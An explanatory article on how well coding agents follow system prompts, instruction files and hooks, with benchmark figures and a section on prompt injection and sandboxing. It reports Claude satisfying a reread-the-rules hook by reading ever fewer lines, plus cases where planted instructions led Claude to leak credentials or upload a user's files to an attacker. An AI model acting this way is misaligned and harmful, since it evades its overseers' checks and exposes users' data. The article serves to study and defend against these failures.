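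The eight models passed 80% to 86% of the checks, but they passed every check in only 10% to 28% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on both measures. If its failures were independent, it would pass all 33 checks less than 1% of the time. It did so 28% of the time, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks. Passing every check is also a harsh standard, since one stray emoji counts as much as a forbidden command.

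The results for Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code show how much compliance varied by source:

| Source of the rules | Single checks passed | Every check from that source passed |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 83% | 32% |
| Reminders | 94% | 82% |
| User's request | 76% | 62% |
| CLAUDE.md | 92% | 75% |
| Skills | 61% | 52% |
| Saved notes from earlier work | 99% | 96% |

For the tasks built around system prompts, Ding and colleagues deliberately chose rules that agents tend to break. The rules in CLAUDE.md were different, so the comparison doesn't show that the model gives CLAUDE.md more weight than the system prompt.

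Some failures seem to be oversights. When the researchers told four of the models which checks they had failed and let them try again, the share of tasks in which they passed every check rose by 7 to 17 percentage points. Even then, no model passed every check in more than 46% of tasks.

A model can pass a check even if the instruction had no effect. For example, a model that never uses emojis will comply with a rule against them whether or not it is given the rule. Huang and colleagues therefore ran tasks with rules left out to see what models do by default. They used these runs, and their own judgement for some rules, to label the rules that go against the default. They then scored 12 models on 60 coding tasks, three times each.

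The models followed 72% to 86% of all rules, but only 66% to 79% of those that went against their defaults. The average gap was 5.8 points, but rules against the default make up about half of the total, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is about 12 points. Developers mostly need instructions for things the model wouldn't do by default, so the lower scores are more relevant to how far they can rely on a prompt.

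A judge model was involved in 87% of those verdicts. When the researchers tried another judge, its verdicts matched the first judge's only 62% of the time, so the exact scores are doubtful. The gap is more reliable, since it appeared in all 12 models and was larger, at 13 points, for rules that a program could check.

McMillan's marker comment gives a cleaner measure. Without the instruction, the agent never wrote `// @tracked` in any of 1,669 functions, so every marker in the other sessions came from the instruction. Even with the instruction, Sonnet 4.6 left the marker out of about a third of functions in the main tests. A 25-line CLAUDE.md worked about as well as a 500-line one, and moving the rule within the file had no detectable effect. The task mattered much more. The agent complied in 83% of functions when adding a simple endpoint, but in only 45% when reworking an existing sidebar.

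### Decline over long sessions

McMillan also found that compliance fell as a session went on. The odds that a function contained the marker fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% compliance would be at about 63% after 15 more functions.

The actual decline was less regular. Much of it came within the first three or four functions, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall fall. The steepest fall was in the analytics dashboard task, where compliance in component files (reusable pieces of the interface) went from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards. Compliance in page files stayed high throughout. McMillan noticed the pattern only after collecting the data and says it needs independent replication.

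In OctoBench, most models also became less likely to pass every check as the number of turns grew, though Opus 4.5 was an exception. But long sessions tend to involve harder tasks and offer more chances to break a rule, so this doesn't prove that the models lost track of their instructions. Neither study followed a single system-prompt rule through a session, and McMillan's sessions had a median of only 14 turns. Agents could follow their prompts better or worse than this over a full day's work with several compactions.

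Repeating the rules might help, depending on how it is done. *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* describes a hook (a script that the harness runs at certain moments) that required Claude to call the file-reading tool to reread a file of coding rules. Claude made the call each time, but after a while it asked for only the first part of the file (30 lines, then 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10), which followed the wording of the instruction without rereading all the rules.

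This is one user's experience, but it suggests a simple improvement. The hook could insert the rules into the conversation, so that the model receives all of them, though it still might not follow them.

One commenter argued that Claude gives little weight to unexplained commands in capital letters and that the user should have given a reason. Giving a reason may help, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply. McMillan explained in the instruction that an internal audit system needed the marker, and the agent still often left it out.

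### Instructions planted in files

Coding agents read a lot of text written by people outside the project, such as documentation for other software. An attacker can plant instructions in that text for the agent to follow, which is called prompt injection. Resisting prompt injection is separate from following the system prompt, so an agent could obey every style rule in its prompt and still follow a planted instruction.

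A model can't ignore all instructions in tool results, because Claude Code puts its own reminders there. The model has to work out which text came from the harness.

In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, planted instructions succeeded in 0.3% of single attempts and 10.0% of the time when the attacker had 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 200 would succeed about 45% of the time. The observed 10.0% suggests that every attempt failed in most of the test scenarios and that a few scenarios were vulnerable.

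Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. These newer figures come from a general benchmark of agents with tools, so they don't show whether resistance in coding has improved since Opus 4.5. They also don't show how much of the resistance comes from the system prompt, since Anthropic doesn't compare results with and without one.

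These low rates apply to text with little authority. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that hid a harmful step among routine ones. Claude leaked credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The order of authority offered no protection because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

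Instruction files raise a similar problem, because a line planted in a project's CLAUDE.md reaches the model in the user role and the harness reloads it in every new session. Anthropic expects the risk from this kind of persistent injection to grow. It is therefore safer to read an unfamiliar project's instruction files before starting the agent.

### Tendencies and enforced limits

Anthropic distinguishes between defences in the model and defences in its environment. System prompts, training and classifiers are defences in the model, and "these shape only what the agent tends to do". Environmental defences, such as sandboxes, virtual machines and network controls, restrict what the agent can do. If a credential never enters the sandbox, no careless user, attacker or model mistake can make the agent leak it from there.

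In the commit example, the instruction "Never commit changes unless the user asks" makes the agent less likely to commit without being asked, but doesn't prevent it. A sandbox that makes the project's `.git` folder read-only does prevent it, because Git can't record a commit without writing there. The benchmarks above measure only how agents tend to behave.

Adding a supervisor makes an agent more likely to stay within its instructions but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run, which means it misses about one in six. Human approval has a similar weakness. Users accepted about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention as they received more of them.

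Enforced limits can also fail when their designers overlook something. The sandbox of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, allowed connections to Anthropic's own API because the product needs them. An outside researcher showed that planted instructions could make Claude use that connection to upload a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credential.

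There is also a good argument for keeping the prompt, because many useful instructions depend on judgement that a fixed rule can't express. A sandbox can keep the agent out of a folder, but it can't determine whether a change goes further than the user wanted, whether a request is ambiguous enough to need a question, or whether an analysis of malware will help a defender or an attacker. Anthropic's malicious-use tests suggest that a prompt can help a lot with the last of these. Anthropic also accepts that the model layer has to compensate where no environmental defence is available.

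A strict limit can also block work the user wants. If `.git` is read-only, the agent can't commit even when asked. A team that doesn't much mind an occasional unwanted commit could rely on the prompt to control local commits, since they are easy to undo. It could then use software to stop the agent from pushing to the shared repository, where a mistake would affect other people.
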